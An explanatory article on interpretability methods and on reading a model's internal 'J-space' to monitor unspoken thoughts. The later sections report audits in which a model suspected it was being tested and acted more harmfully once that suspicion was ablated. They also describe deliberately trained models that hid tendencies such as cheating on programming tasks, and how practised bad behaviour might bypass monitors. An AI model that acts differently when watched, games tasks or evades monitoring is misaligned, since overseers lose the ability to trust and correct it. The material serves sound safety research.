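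The explanation is plausible, but the injections may also have differed in relative size. Every vector had a fixed length, while the residual stream normally grows with depth, so the same injection was probably a smaller disturbance in later layers. The researchers also observed the attention heads without removing them, so it is unclear whether the model's answer depended on them.

This kind of tracking can show that an effect has spread throughout the network, but not that anything there uses it. The model could find the disturbed sentence without a shared store, because attention heads can respond to an unusual activation regardless of its meaning. Hahami and colleagues attribute this ability to general-purpose mechanisms, not to a circuit specialized for introspection. The comparison with Claude is indirect because Claude had to name the planted concept rather than locate it.

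### Choosing a method

No single method suits every claim about a change of state that is spread across a network. Much of the disagreement about workspaces comes from using evidence for one claim to support another.

| Hypothesis | Method | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Several places hold backup copies | Patching sites separately, then together | Only the joint patch has a large effect |
| Many processes share one code | Distributed alignment search | Directions found with one kind of question work for others |
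| The model builds an answer in steps | Attribution graph, checked by patching | Removing a step changes the answer as the graph predicts |
| Content exists only in a combination | Information decomposition | Two parts together predict what neither can alone |
| Content spreads suddenly from one place | Perturbation tracking | The number of components affected jumps at one layer |

The last row needs a comparison with pushes in random directions, because a large enough push in any direction will eventually affect most of a network.

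### An experiment on which the accounts differ

A test comparing the workspace and distributed accounts should avoid the J-lens, because it selects directions by their effect on words. Researchers could write passages that imply a country without naming it, each followed by a question about the country's capital, language, continent or currency. They would then run a distributed alignment search separately for each of the four kinds of question, looking for a few directions that encode the country. Each search should cover only middle layers, before the answer appears, and use only half of the countries.

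Next they would use each of the four sets of directions to swap the remaining countries in all four kinds of question, which gives sixteen success rates. If the model has a shared representation of the country, directions found with questions about capitals should also change its answers about currency and language, so all sixteen rates should be high. If each process has its own representation, only the four rates for matching questions should be high, and the other twelve should be no higher than with random directions. A mixed pattern, in which capitals and languages share directions but currencies don't, would fit neither account in its simple form.

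High rates throughout would not settle whether the country is held in a store of limited size or just has its own code that four circuits can read. A second stage could test this by having the model do mental arithmetic at the end of the passage, which tends to keep other content out of the J-space. The researchers would save the model's state at that point and ask all four questions from it. They would also have to block attention from the questions to the hints in the passage, or the model could work out the country again for each question.

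Suppose each question now fails in 20 per cent of trials. If four separate copies of the country fail independently, all four questions will fail together in only 0.16 per cent of trials (0.2⁴). If the questions all draw on a single store and the country drops out of it, they could fail together in nearly 20 per cent of trials. Some joint failures would occur because some passages are harder than others, so the experiment would need the same passages without the arithmetic as a baseline. Each step uses an existing technique, and open models are good enough for at least the first stage.

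### Monitoring one store

These questions matter in practice because companies want to know what a model is thinking when its answer doesn't reveal it. If important thoughts pass through one shared store, a monitor can read that store and ignore most of the rest. Reading an activation with the J-lens takes little more than two matrix multiplications. If the information is fully distributed, a monitor would have to watch many routes, and its designers might need to know in advance which ones matter for each kind of behaviour.

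Anthropic has tried this in safety audits of its own models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens showed unspoken assessments, including suspicion that a scenario was a test, recognition that some information was fraudulent, and signs of an intention to deceive. Some of these appeared before the model had written anything. In one set of tests, the researchers ablated the J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and the number in which it took a harmful action rose from none to 13 of 180. The suspicion had therefore been affecting the model's behaviour, although the model still behaved well in most runs without it.

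The audits also covered two models that researchers had trained to have hidden bad tendencies. On ordinary requests that gave no reason for suspicion, the J-lens showed words related to those tendencies, and it showed almost none in comparable models without the training. Because the researchers knew what each model was hiding, this is a better test of a monitor than a striking example from a single transcript, though it is easier than real monitoring because they knew which words to count.

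Even an accurate list of words can mislead a monitor. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared both when a model recognised someone else's deception and when it was preparing its own. Results from open models suggest that the J-space doesn't reliably record who is doing what to whom, so a monitor that raises an alarm at such words will sometimes flag a model that only suspects someone else of fraud. A person or another method has to check the context.

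Finding nothing suspicious in the J-space is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all strategic or misaligned thinking passes through it, and they say a sufficiently practised bad behaviour might bypass it, as routine tasks like breaking lines of text do. The behaviour a model has practised most would then be the hardest to catch. The little evidence available is mildly reassuring. In one of the deliberately misaligned models, the telltale words appeared after the model had only read documents about cheating on programming tasks, and they became more common after reinforcement learning gave it practice in cheating. Later safety training made the words less common, but they still appeared and some of the bad behaviour remained.

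That model may not have had enough practice. Researchers could continue the training well past the point where the cheating becomes reliable and read the J-space at regular intervals. If the words faded while the cheating continued, researchers could use joint patching and attribution graphs to look for the route that had replaced the words. A monitor could then watch that route as well.
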